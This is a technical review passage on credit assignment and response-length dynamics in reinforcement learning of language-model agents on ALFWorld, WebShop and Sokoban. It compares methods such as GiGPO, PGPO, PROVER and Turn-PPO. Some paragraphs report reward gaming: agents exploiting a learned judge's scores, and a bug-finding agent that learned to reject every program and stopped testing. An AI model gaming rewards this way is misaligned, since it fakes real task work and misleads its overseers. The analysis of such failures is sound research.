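The condition on end states is easy to overlook when episodes have a turn limit. If the program leaves the potential at 0.1 when time runs out, the agent gets a small extra reward for holding the egg at that moment. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning, since a potential that is 0 everywhere meets its conditions but gives the agent no extra guidance. The ideal potential would be the chance of eventual success, because a mistake would then lower the reward on the turn when the agent made it. Nobody knows that chance in advance, but a batch of trajectories provides some evidence about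 it.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Eight attempts at one household task will pass through many of the same situations. Feng and colleagues use this overlap in GiGPO, which redistributes the outcome reward without a critic or extra trajectories.

1. Sample eight trajectories from the same starting state and give each its usual GRPO advantage, $A^E$.
2. Collect all turns on which the agent saw exactly the same observation, whether they come from different trajectories or from one. Each such collection is a step group, and the observation it shares is its anchor state.
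3. For every turn, compute the discounted return $R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$, the sum of the rewards from that turn on, shrunk according to their delay.
4. Subtract the mean return of the step group, and optionally divide by its standard deviation. The result is the step advantage, $A^S$.
5. Give every token of the turn the advantage $A^E+\omega A^S$ and apply the clipped objective as before. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 and did not tune it.

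Suppose three trajectories make up the whole group and all pass through one state. From there, one succeeds after 5 steps, another after 10, and the third fails. With a reward of 1 for success, a discount of 0.95 and no division by the standard deviation, the turns at the shared state get these values:

| What follows the shared state | Discounted return | Step advantage | Trajectory advantage | Sum |
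|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 5 steps | 0.774 | +0.316 | +0.333 | +0.650 |
| Success after 10 steps | 0.599 | +0.141 | +0.333 | +0.475 |
| Failure | 0 | −0.458 | −0.667 | −1.124 |

GRPO would score the two successes equally. GiGPO scores the faster one higher only because the discount lowers the return with each extra step. With $\gamma=1$, both would have a return of 1.

The comparison also works within a single trajectory. Feng and colleagues describe a WebShop agent that clicks the wrong item, returns to the results page, and then clicks the right one. Both clicks start from the same page, so they belong to the same step group, and the wrong click has the lower return because it is more steps away from the purchase.

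Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B achieved a success rate of 86.7% on ALFWorld when trained using GiGPO with division by the standard deviation, compared with 72.8% using GRPO. On WebShop, the rates were 65.0% and 56.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model also did better with GiGPO, achieving 90.8% rather than 77.6% on ALFWorld and 72.8% rather than 66.1% on WebShop. Removing either of the two advantages made results clearly worse. The extra computation took about half a second in a training round of roughly six minutes, or 0.15%. The paper reports 0.002%, which seems to be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage.

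Early in training, many of GiGPO's comparisons come from the untrained agent repeatedly returning to the same states. After 10 rounds of training on ALFWorld, more than a fifth of the step groups contained ten or more visits. After 140 rounds, most groups contained six to eight, or roughly one visit per trajectory. At every point Feng and colleagues examined, fewer than 35% of groups contained only one visit.

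### How much of a step advantage is noise?

The return from a turn depends on everything the agent does afterwards, so a step advantage can reward or punish an action for events that had nothing to do with it. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which two trajectories reach the same product page and both correctly choose the flavour "three meat". One completes the purchase in 8 steps, while the other goes on to browse more pages and takes 23. GiGPO gives the identical click an advantage of +3.33 in the short trajectory and −1.51 in the long one.

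Their remedy is to multiply each group's step advantages by a weight

$$w(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The weight is the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. It is near 1 if different actions reliably lead to different results, and near 0 if the same action leads sometimes to success and sometimes to failure. In the shopping example, the two advantages become +1.07 and +0.35, which implies a weight of about 0.15.

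With Qwen2.5-7B, AdaStep had a success rate of 97.7% in ALFWorld's familiar rooms, compared with 92.7% for GiGPO, and 82.4% on WebShop, compared with 77.6%. With Qwen3-1.7B, the gain on WebShop was under one point, well within the spread between runs.

Estimating the weight requires a group with at least two different actions and at least two returns for each. Many groups don't meet this requirement, and AdaStep keeps the full step advantage for them. When Wang and colleagues discarded it instead, ALFWorld success fell from 97.6% to 92.2%, so even a noisy comparison seems to be better than none.

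### When the same observation hides different situations

Unlike noise, a faulty comparison does not average out with enough data. In ALFWorld, the message on arriving at a closed cabinet is the same whether the agent is carrying a hot mug or nothing, so GiGPO puts both visits in one step group. The agent with the mug may be two commands from success, so almost anything it does there looks good by comparison, while a sensible move by the empty-handed agent looks bad.

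He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, measured this problem by grouping turns that shared both the current observation and the history in the prompt. They used the advantages within these groups as the standard. GiGPO's step advantages deviated noticeably from these, and GRPO's deviated much more. But such strict matches were rare and the groups were small, so an agent trained on them alone would learn from little data and noisy estimates.

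HGPO compares each turn with other turns in several groups, which differ in how much recent history has to match. The loosest group includes all turns with the same current observation. The next also requires the same previous observation, and so on up to $K$ steps back. HGPO computes an advantage in each group and averages them with weights proportional to $(k+1)^\alpha$, where $k$ is the number of earlier observations that have to match. With $K=2$ and $\alpha=1$, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from the loosest group to the strictest.

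He and colleagues support this by calculating the variance of the average, adding up the variances of the separate advantages. That is valid only if the advantages are uncorrelated. Here every strict group lies inside a looser one and shares its data, so averaging reduces noise by less than they calculated.

Stricter matching has had mixed results. When Wang and colleagues ran HGPO to compare it with AdaStep, it beat GiGPO on ALFWorld by about 4 points with Qwen3-4B and 2 points with Qwen2.5-7B. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, however, it reached 43.4%, against 64.6% for GiGPO.

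A likely drawback of matching histories is that many turns are left without a useful comparison. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, counted these turns during their own training with matched histories. The step advantage was zero for 33.7% of turns on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld, either because no other turn matched or because all the matching turns had the same return.

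### Crediting the move from one state to the next

If success is the only reward, every turn of a failed trajectory has a return of 0, so GiGPO can't distinguish good turns from bad ones when it compares failures at the same state. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two failed attempts at heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Both agents stand in front of the closed cabinet. One opens it and then wanders off, while the other tries to go to the cabinet, where it already is. GiGPO gives both actions the same step advantage.

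PGPO separates them by the state each action leads to. It estimates the potential of a state as the average discounted return over all visits to it in the group. If the agent opened the cabinet in other trajectories and went on to succeed, the open cabinet has a high potential, and opening it gets credit even in a trajectory that later fails. The credit for a turn is the potential of the next state minus that of the current one. PGPO standardises these differences among turns that start from the same state, then adds them to GiGPO's step advantage with a weight that shrinks as the task's success rate rises.

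#### Does PGPO inherit the shaping theorem?

PGPO uses the same difference of potentials as the 1999 theorem, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it, and Zheng and colleagues don't claim that it does. The theorem assumes a fixed potential, whereas PGPO recomputes its potentials from every new group of trajectories, so they change with the policy and with random variation in sampling. The theorem also requires the differences to be added to the reward unchanged, so that they cancel over the episode. They no longer cancel in PGPO because it subtracts a different mean and divides by a different standard deviation at every state.

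The policy gradient provides a better justification. If the potentials were the true expected returns under the current policy, the difference between them would correctly estimate an action's advantage, as a change in a critic's prediction does. PGPO is therefore sound to the extent that its averages accurately estimate those returns, though the standardisation distorts the averages somewhat.

PGPO's weighting gives its potentials the most influence on tasks where no attempt succeeds. But if all eight attempts fail and there are no other rewards, every average return is 0, so every potential and every difference between potentials is also 0. The method can carry information from successes to failures within a group, but it can't help with a task that the agent never completes.

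#### Passing credit further back

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAGPO*, use the same kind of average, $\bar V(s)$, as a substitute for a critic. For each turn they compute the surprise

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t)$$

and pass it backwards through the episode with $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$. With their settings of $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.8$, each turn receives 76% of the credit of the turn after it. GAGPO drops the trajectory advantage altogether, because adding the same amount to every turn blurs the contrast between them.

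With Qwen2.5-1.5B, GAGPO reached 93.5% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on WebShop. In the same code, GiGPO reached 88.1% and 62.5%. Its WebShop result was below GRPO's 66.4%, whereas Feng and colleagues reported that GiGPO did better than GRPO there. GAGPO also replaces each token's importance ratio with an average over the whole response, so the comparison with GiGPO doesn't isolate the effect of the new credit rule.

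The backward pass can assign credit to turns whose observation occurred only once, but that credit may be misleading because the "average" return of a state with one visit is that visit's own return. In the three-trajectory example above, suppose that each trajectory came to the shared state from a state that no other trajectory visited. Before normalisation, GAGPO gives the turn leading into the shared state about −0.06 in the fast success and +0.09 in the failure. In the success, the estimated value falls from the trajectory's own high return to the group's average, while in the failure it rises to that average from a low return. Judging by the results, this does little harm when most states recur, but it would matter more in an environment where few do.

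Fan and Liu's method, ProGPO, handles rarely visited states more carefully. It keeps HGPO's strict matching for comparing actions and uses potentials as a separate source of credit, mainly for turns that have no valid comparison. When fewer than three turns share an observation, it borrows returns from the five most similar states, judged by the language model's internal representation of the text. It then combines estimates based on shorter and longer histories, giving more weight to estimates that come from many visits with similar returns.

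In Fan and Liu's runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, this approach reached 90.1% success on ALFWorld, compared with 87.8% for the best competing method, and 71.5% on WebShop, compared with 67.6%. These gains are modest for so much added complexity, but the approach does address the fragmentation that strict matching causes.

GiGPO and PGPO compare a transition only with others from the same state, so a slightly better choice in a trivial situation can earn as much credit as the decisive move of the episode. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, treat states as the nodes of a graph and actions as its edges. They standardise the gain in value along each edge against all the edges in the group, so larger steps towards the goal earn more credit. They also keep the same-state comparison and the trajectory advantage, and report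 gains over GRPO of up to 22.2 points on ALFWorld and 14.4 on WebShop.

#### Using the environment's own messages

None of these methods uses the reply that a text environment already gives to each command. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scores these replies with simple rules. A reply such as "Nothing happens" counts as −1, and one beginning "You open" or "You pick up" counts as +1. A run of unproductive replies lowers the score further. The method turns the score into a factor and multiplies the turn's discounted return by it.

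These rules add new information, as an extra reward would, but the agent can't exploit them to gain reward in a failed episode, because any factor times a return of 0 is still 0. For the same reason, they can't identify the useful steps of a failed trajectory, even though the replies would often reveal them. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method reached 95.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 90.9% for GiGPO. Huo and colleagues copied the baseline figures from another paper, however.

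### Learning a critic for whole turns

Averaging over repeated visits works in a simulated kitchen with a few dozen locations. It is less promising for an agent that edits code or reads web pages, where two trajectories may never contain exactly the same text. A critic does not need exact repeats, because it is a neural network that can predict similar returns for similar situations.

PPO uses a critic, which in language-model training usually predicts a value at every token. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this works poorly for multi-turn tasks. Each step within a response adds one token that the model chose, while the step between responses adds a whole observation from the environment. They suspect that a critic trained on both kinds of step learns an average that fits neither.

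Discounting per token is also a problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 2,000 tokens later shrinks to about two billionths of its value, so Li and colleagues had to set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1. This leaves only the simplest advantage estimate, the final reward minus the critic's prediction.

Turn-PPO treats a whole response as one action. The critic makes one prediction per turn, at the last token of the observation, before the agent starts writing. The advantage is computed from the change in prediction between one turn and the next. A discount of 0.99 per turn leaves 90% of a reward ten turns away, so $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ become usable again, and Li and colleagues settled on 0.99 and 0.9. Clipping also applies to the whole response.

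| Average reward | GRPO | PPO, critic per token | PPO, critic per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The per-turn critic scored higher in every row of the table, but its gains on WebShop were only 0.01 to 0.03, and the table doesn't report the spread between runs. The gains on Sokoban were larger, probably because one bad push there can hurt the rest of the episode, which makes it more useful to know which turn was the mistake. The change in clipping may also have contributed. The new method discarded far more updates than per-token clipping did, which could have made training more stable by itself.

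A critic also needs careful tuning. Li and colleagues found that its learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and that slight changes could make a run fail. The critic worked best when every trajectory in a batch came from a different task, whereas GRPO needs several attempts at the same task.

### Letting a model judge the steps

A language model can also score how good each step in a trajectory was. This method needs neither repeated states nor a critic trained from scratch, and the scores can reflect the meaning of the text. For instance, they may account for the fact that washing a pot does not cool it. A designer can use the scores directly as step rewards or use a model trained to predict them.

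Training optimises the judge's score, so it can also reinforce the judge's mistakes. If the judge awards a point for every sensible-looking action, that point is an arbitrary bonus in the sense of the shaping theorem, and an agent can collect more points by taking more such actions without ever finishing the task. A learned judge also becomes less reliable as the agent's behaviour drifts away from the judge's training examples.

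In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this kind of exploitation for single responses. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The evidence for multi-turn agents is less direct. Jung and colleagues give exploitation as one reason to distrust a judge's scores, but their experiments measure task success and do not show whether an agent learned to exploit its judge.

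The PROVER experiments test whether a judge is more useful for choosing which steps to examine than for scoring them. The judge sees a successful trajectory and failed attempts at the same task, and picks a segment of at most four turns that may have made the difference. The program then restores the environment to the moment before the segment and lets the current policy continue from there eight times. It does the same from the moment after the segment. If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, the difference becomes a bonus for the tokens in the segment. Otherwise, the judge's choice does not affect the advantage.

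Jung and colleagues compared PROVER with CriticSearch, which turns a judge's verdict on each action directly into credit. Both methods used the same judge.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, GRPO | 84.1% | 42.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, CriticSearch | 85.1% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, PROVER | 90.8% | 47.7% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
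| Qwen3.5-4B, CriticSearch | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, PROVER | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

Direct scores usually helped a little, but on WebShop the smaller model did worse with them than with GRPO. Checking the judge's choices against fresh attempts did better in five of the six comparisons. Giving GRPO as many extra trajectories as PROVER uses did not produce these gains.

In the checks on document search, 62.5% of the segments the judge picked had a positive measured effect, compared with 19.5% of segments picked at random. The judge's picks were better than random, but a method that used them without checking would have rewarded many segments for which there was no evidence of a benefit. Some of those segments may still have been useful, because eight attempts on each side give only a rough measurement. At a success rate of one half, the standard error of the difference is 25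 percentage points.

Rough estimates can also reward segments that have no effect. PROVER ignores negative estimates, so in the same situation such a segment would still earn an average bonus of about 0.1 by chance. This is small compared with the advantage of 0.75 that a successful attempt receives when two of eight attempts succeed.

PROVER generated between 2% and 17% more text than GRPO, depending on the environment. Its harder requirement is that the program must be able to restore the environment to the exact state it was in partway through an episode. This is easy in a text game, but an agent that has sent an email or placed an order on a live website can't return to the earlier state and try again from there eight more times.

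## Why do responses shrink in some training runs and grow in others?

The rewards described so far score actions and outcomes, not the length of the reasoning an agent writes before it acts, but training still changes that length a great deal. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained an agent on Sokoban, and its reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find bugs in programs, and its output grew by almost a third in 50 steps.

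### Three lengths that can move apart

The number of tokens an agent writes in an episode is its average response length multiplied by the number of turns. Some papers use "response length" for the average per turn and others for the total, so two papers that seem to disagree may have measured different things.

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate live websites from screenshots. During training, its responses grew longer, but its episodes used fewer turns and fewer tokens overall. Deng and colleagues' agent showed two other combinations of response and episode length.

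| Agent and comparison | Tokens per turn | Turns per episode | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, over 80 training iterations | rose | 14.0 → 8.9 | 10,900 → 7,900 |
| Bug finding, over 50 steps without length control | about 2,500 → 3,300 | 9 → 9 | 22,600 → 29,500 |
| Bug finding on hard problems, before and after full training | about 4,300 → 2,600 | 16.2 → 17.8 | 70,000 → 46,900 |

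The second row gives medians from training and the third gives averages from a test set, so their values are not comparable. The full training run also included phases in which long successful episodes lost some reward. In the second and third rows, tokens per turn is the total divided by the number of turns. The total in the first row must include text that the agent did not write, because 14 responses of about 300 tokens add up to only about 4,200.

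Deng and colleagues point out that a limit on turns would not have stopped the growth in the second row, because all of it happened within turns. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) also reports a case where token use did not follow the number of turns, in agents that answer questions by searching documents. One version of its method used slightly more turns than ordinary reinforcement learning (5.66 against 5.41) but 23% fewer tokens on easy questions, and it answered correctly slightly more often.

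### Runs in which responses shrink

*RAGEN* reports the length of the reasoning block in tokens. Wang and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model for these environments and also trained agents to answer without reasoning.

| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 66.0 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Bandit, no reasoning | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Reversed bandit | 68.8 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
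| Reversed bandit, no reasoning | 12.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Sokoban | 307.1 | 104.6 | 89.5 |
| Sokoban, no reasoning | 68.6 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

The bandit's two options are named after professions, and the riskier option has the riskier-sounding name, such as Trader rather than Librarian. The reversed bandit swaps the payoffs, so the names are misleading.

Responses from the agents without reasoning are still about 12 and 60 tokens long, so the counts probably include the action and its tags. If they do, the bandit agent was writing only about 5 tokens of reasoning by step 200, and the Sokoban agent about 30.

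In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) plotted output length for eight more training runs, and it fell in all of them. The runs cover seven environments, not the eight stated in the paper, because Sokoban appears twice. The other six are FrozenLake, robot manipulation, navigation, vector graphics and two tests of spatial reasoning.

A falling response length is weak evidence of template collapse, in which reasoning no longer depends on the situation. The paper treats this decline as a sign of collapse, but one of the two Sokoban runs used a filter that kept the reasoning more dependent on the situation, and its responses still got shorter. The filter selects tasks whose attempts earn different rewards.

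### Runs in which responses grow

Deng and colleagues' agent receives a programming problem and a candidate solution. It can run code to test the solution, then must say whether the solution is correct and, if not, supply an input that breaks it. As the agent's output grew longer, the share of aborted episodes rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, nearly all because they ran out of time.

To find out why their website agent's responses grew longer, Yang and colleagues searched them for phrases typical of particular kinds of reasoning. Responses that summarised the episode so far rose from 14.5% to 21.4% of steps, and their average length grew from 332 to 542 tokens. Those that diagnosed an obstacle rose from 14.2% to 23.7% of steps and from 273 to 440 tokens. Responses with none of the phrases grew only from 282 to 325 tokens. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to write more where it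 mattered.

That may be right, but the method exaggerates the contrast. A long response is more likely to contain any given phrase, so grouping responses by phrase puts many of the longest ones in the phrase groups. Some of the difference would appear even if every kind of response had grown equally.

Responses can also shrink in one run and grow in another in the same environment. In *T²PO*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on WebShop with GiGPO and with their own method, which cuts off reasoning once the model's uncertainty about its next tokens stops changing. Average output length dropped sharply over the first 50 training steps with GiGPO but rose over the first 20 with T²PO. By the end, T²PO's responses were nonetheless about 20% shorter than GiGPO's.

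T²PO is meant to prevent *overthinking*, in which the agent keeps writing without getting closer to a decision. In one example, a GiGPO agent has to find a brown men's shirt with a women's fit. None of the products on the page match. The agent repeatedly compares their fabrics, prices and fits when it only needs to open the next page of results, and it reaches the token limit before it writes an action.

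### Does reasoning earn anything in simple environments?

Wang and colleagues suggest in *RAGEN* that reasoning fades because simple strategies are enough when there are few possible actions. Their comparison with agents trained without reasoning gives some support to this.

| Training environment | Test environment | Success with reasoning | Success without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Bandit with new names | 100% | 81.25% |
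| Bandit | Reversed bandit | 67.58% | 56.25% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban | 21.48% | 20.73% |
| Sokoban | Sokoban with new vocabulary | 18.75% | 26.17% |
| Sokoban | Larger Sokoban | 2.34% | 2.73% |
| Sokoban | FrozenLake | 19.92% | 19.53% |

Reasoning helped on the bandit but made almost no difference on ordinary Sokoban. With new vocabulary, the agent without reasoning did better by 7.4 percentage points. Each success rate comes from 256 test cases, so this gap is about two standard errors and could still be due to chance.

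The explanation fits Sokoban better than the bandit, where reasoning shrank even though it helped. It is also incomplete for Sokoban. If reasoning made no difference to the reward, training would not favor longer or shorter reasoning on average, and its length should drift up or down at random. A steady fall of 71% suggests that longer responses did worse. A model this small may reason its way to a worse move. A longer response also has more chances to break the required format, which carries a penalty of 0.1 in *RAGEN*.

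### Can the reward tell sound reasoning from luck?

Wang and colleagues' other explanation is that a late, infrequent reward is the same for coherent reasoning as for trial and error that happens to succeed. They found trajectories with incoherent or invented reasoning that still earned high rewards.

This explains why the reasoning did not improve, but not why it got shorter. Luck adds noise to the updates without favouring long or short responses. Delayed reward can't be the main cause either, because the bandit has only one turn and responses there shrank by 73%, about as much as on Sokoban.

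An agent has a stronger reason to stop reasoning when a shortcut works reliably, and one run by Deng and colleagues shows how this can happen. They rewarded the agent only for correctly judging whether a program would pass. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the agent could earn most of the reward by rejecting everything. Average tool calls per episode fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of episodes with none rose from 45% to over 70%. The training reward went up, but accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

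In Deng and colleagues' main design, correctly rejecting a program earns only 0.05, while finding an input that breaks it earns 0.75. Under this reward, the agent's output grew until they introduced length control. They measured the earlier change in tool calls and this one in tokens, so the comparison is not exact. It is still the clearest evidence here that the agent's effort depends on whether it can earn the reward without investigating.

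### Do harder tasks repay longer reasoning?

The reversed bandit fits this explanation. The agent has to learn that the names are misleading, and its responses end up 74% longer than on the ordinary bandit. The search agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning also wrote more on hard questions than on easy ones (4,065 tokens compared with 3,532). But agents may write more on hard questions because they are stuck, since the shirt example shows that a long response can come from confusion.

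Difficulty alone also doesn't explain why responses shrank on Sokoban, which requires planning. Response length may depend more on whether the reasoning contains information that the agent will need later. Yang and colleagues keep all of the agent's past reasoning in the prompt but only its latest screenshot, so by turn 12, a summary written on turn 5 may be the only record of an earlier page. When they removed past reasoning from the prompt, success fell on all three benchmarks.

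| Benchmark | Past reasoning kept | Past reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 70.1% | 55.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 65.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepShop | 63.3% | 54.7% |

A Sokoban agent has little to remember because each observation shows the current grid. An ALFWorld agent has a lot to remember, but Feng and colleagues' prompt drops its past reasoning, so a careful summary can help only with the next action. This could explain why the website agent learned to write longer summaries while agents in other environments wrote less. None of these studies tested this directly, for example by training the same ALFWorld agent with and without its past reasoning and comparing response lengths.

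### Do length limits push responses down?

A response that reaches its token limit usually stops before giving an action. The environment then has nothing to carry out, and the agent wastes a turn and may receive a format penalty. If long responses often end this way, training will make them less likely even when their reasoning is good.

In *T²PO*, Wang and colleagues trained agents with response limits of 300, 500 and 700 tokens. At 300 tokens, many responses were cut off under both methods. Raising the limit from 500 to 700 left the final length almost unchanged. A tight limit can therefore force short responses, but it doesn't explain why they stayed short when the limit was higher.

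The limit may also explain why T²PO's responses grew at first. The method cuts off the reasoning and starts the action tag, so a long response still leads to an action. Training is then less likely to discourage long reasoning in general.

The bug-finding agent had almost the opposite incentive. Deng and colleagues gave zero reward to episodes that exceeded the token limit, but they did not train on episodes that ran out of time. By the end of the run without length control, more than a quarter of episodes were aborted, nearly all because they ran out of time. Many of the slowest attempts therefore had no effect on training, which removed one source of pressure to write less.

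### How does averaging the loss favour some lengths?

The training objective itself can favour long or short responses, depending on how the program averages over tokens. Suppose that response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and that $m_i$ is the mean of the clipped objective over those tokens. For a group of $G$ responses, the two common averages are

$$L_{\text{response}}=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_G}{G}\qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{token}}=\frac{T_1m_1+T_2m_2+\dots+T_Gm_G}{T_1+T_2+\dots+T_G}$$

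GRPO originally averaged token losses within each response and then across responses. This gives every response the same total weight, so a token in a long response counts less than one in a short response. Another method weights each response by its length, so every token counts the same.

Take the earlier group of eight attempts, in which two succeed with an advantage of +1.73 and six fail with −0.58. Under the first average, each token's push is proportional to the advantage divided by the response length:

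| | Response of 50 tokens | Response of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.0346 | +0.00346 |
| Failure | −0.0116 | −0.00116 |

A token in the short failure has ten times the weight of a token in the long one. Training therefore suppresses short failures more strongly, and the failures that remain tend to be longer. It also reinforces short successes more strongly than long ones, which favours shorter responses. Zichen Liu and colleagues described this bias in 2025.

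#### How strong is the bias?

These two effects partly cancel in GRPO. With $k$ successes in a group of $G$ responses, the advantages of the successes sum to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ and those of the failures to $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias should therefore have little effect in GRPO and a larger one in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

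The measured effects are small or hard to interpret. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 steps of GRPO on school mathematics, incorrect answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. This matches the predicted direction, but the measurement used only 100 questions.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared training on correct answers alone with training on both correct and incorrect answers. Including incorrect answers made outputs longer, and the incorrect outputs grew the most. According to the paper, researchers may mistake this growth for a model learning to reason. But leaving out incorrect answers changes more than the length bias, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that bias.

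#### What changes when every token counts equally?

Averaging over tokens removes this bias but makes the balance between successes and failures depend on their lengths. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total weight of each side is then proportional to its average response length. If successes average 100 tokens and failures average 300, failures get three times the total weight. Huang and colleagues call this a bias too, but unlike dividing by each response's length, it is consistent with the basic policy gradient, which also sums over every token.

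The paper compared the two averages on mathematics, using two models and two sets of training problems. Averaging over tokens reached higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, but averaging within responses had higher final accuracy, also in three. The paper's own method averages over tokens separately for successes and failures, then weights the two results by the number of responses. It had the best final accuracy in three settings, although in two of those the margin was only about 0.3 percentage points.

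For agents, the effect also depends on what the program counts as a response. *RAGEN* treats a whole trajectory as one sample, so dividing by length favours failures with many tokens, whether from longer reasoning or more turns. *ARLArena* treats each turn as a sample, so dividing by length affects only the length of a turn. But a failed episode of 50 turns then supplies five times as many samples as a ten-turn success, so successes and failures no longer have equal weight, even under the average meant to balance them.

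In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues compared the two averages using 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models.

| | Average over tokens | Average within responses first |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, success | 62.36% | 72.61% |
| WebShop, success | 57.71% | 51.29% |
| Sokoban, success | 83.90% | 68.73% |
| AIME mathematics, solved in four attempts | 49.96% | 27.55% |
| Overall average | 46.16 | 39.23 |

The overall average is higher when every token counts equally, but it combines success rates with task scores on very different scales. On the three agent tasks alone, the average success rates are 68.0% and 64.2%. Averaging within responses raised success on ALFWorld by 10 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 16.4%.

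Wang and colleagues attribute the large drop in success on mathematics to the wide variation in response length, which makes token weights more unequal. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the same average helped on ALFWorld and hurt on Sokoban. The comparison measures success, not response length, so it can't show whether the choice of average made responses longer or shorter.

The bias is clear in the formula, but these results give little reason to think it causes most of the changes in length. It pushes the lengths of successful and failed responses in opposite directions, and *RAGEN*'s reasoning shrank by far more than the few percent measured in mathematics.

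### When is a shorter response a better one?

A lower token count can mean that an agent has become more efficient or that it has stopped investigating. The bug-finding agent clearly became more efficient. After full training, it used 33% fewer tokens on hard problems, while the share of faulty programs it broke rose from 46% to 79%. The version rewarded only for its verdict also did less work, but it stopped running tests and became no more accurate on new programs.

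Sokoban is harder to judge. In *RAGEN*, the agents with and without reasoning each solved only about a fifth of the puzzles, so the reasoning agent lost little by writing less. This shows that the small model's reasoning was not helping, but not that planning is unnecessary. Reasoning might have helped a larger model, or one that had first learned to plan from examples.

Testing on changed tasks helps separate these cases. On the bandit, the agents with and without reasoning differed by 19 percentage points when the options had new names. A test on the original names could have missed this difference if both agents had learned which name to choose. To find out whether shortened reasoning still matters, researchers should therefore remove it and test the agent on unfamiliar tasks as well as the training tasks.

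A fall in the number of turns needs the same care. Yang and colleagues' agent learned to finish in fewer turns while its success rate rose, so it wasted less effort. A fall is different when a limit cuts off an agent that was acting as if it had more turns left. Zhu and colleagues' trained models lost their lead under short turn limits, even though those limits still left plenty of room to improve.

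## How can response length and episode length be controlled?

The most direct way to shorten responses is to take away reward for length. Nanbeige LLM Lab (2026), in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B*, used such a penalty while training the reasoning of a small open model. Response $i$ to problem $q$ receives

$$r_i = r_i^{\text{task}}-\alpha\,p_q\left[\frac{L_i-b_q}{L_{\max}-b_q}\right]_0^1$$

where $L_i$ is the response length, $L_{\max}$ the longest length allowed, $b_q$ a length budget for the problem, and $p_q$ the share of responses in the group that are correct. The bracket turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. A response within the budget therefore loses nothing, and one at the maximum length loses $\alpha p_q$. The budget is the median length of correct responses from earlier versions of the model, and it stays fixed during training.

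### How a penalty can reward a short failure

The factor $p_q$ does important work. Suppose a group has four responses, the budget is 200 tokens, the maximum is 1,000 and $\alpha=0.5$. One response succeeds with 600 tokens, and the other three fail. These are the GRPO advantages under four versions of the reward:

| | No penalty | Penalty without $p_q$ | Penalty with $p_q$ | Penalty on successes only |
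|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 600 tokens | +1.73 | +1.59 | +1.72 | +1.73 |
| Failure, 200 tokens | −0.58 | +0.12 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| Two failures, 1,000 tokens each | −0.58 | −0.86 | −0.67 | −0.58 |

Without $p_q$, the success keeps a reward of 0.75 and the two long failures drop to −0.5, so the group's mean reward is slightly below zero. The short failure's reward of 0 is above the mean, so training makes it more likely.

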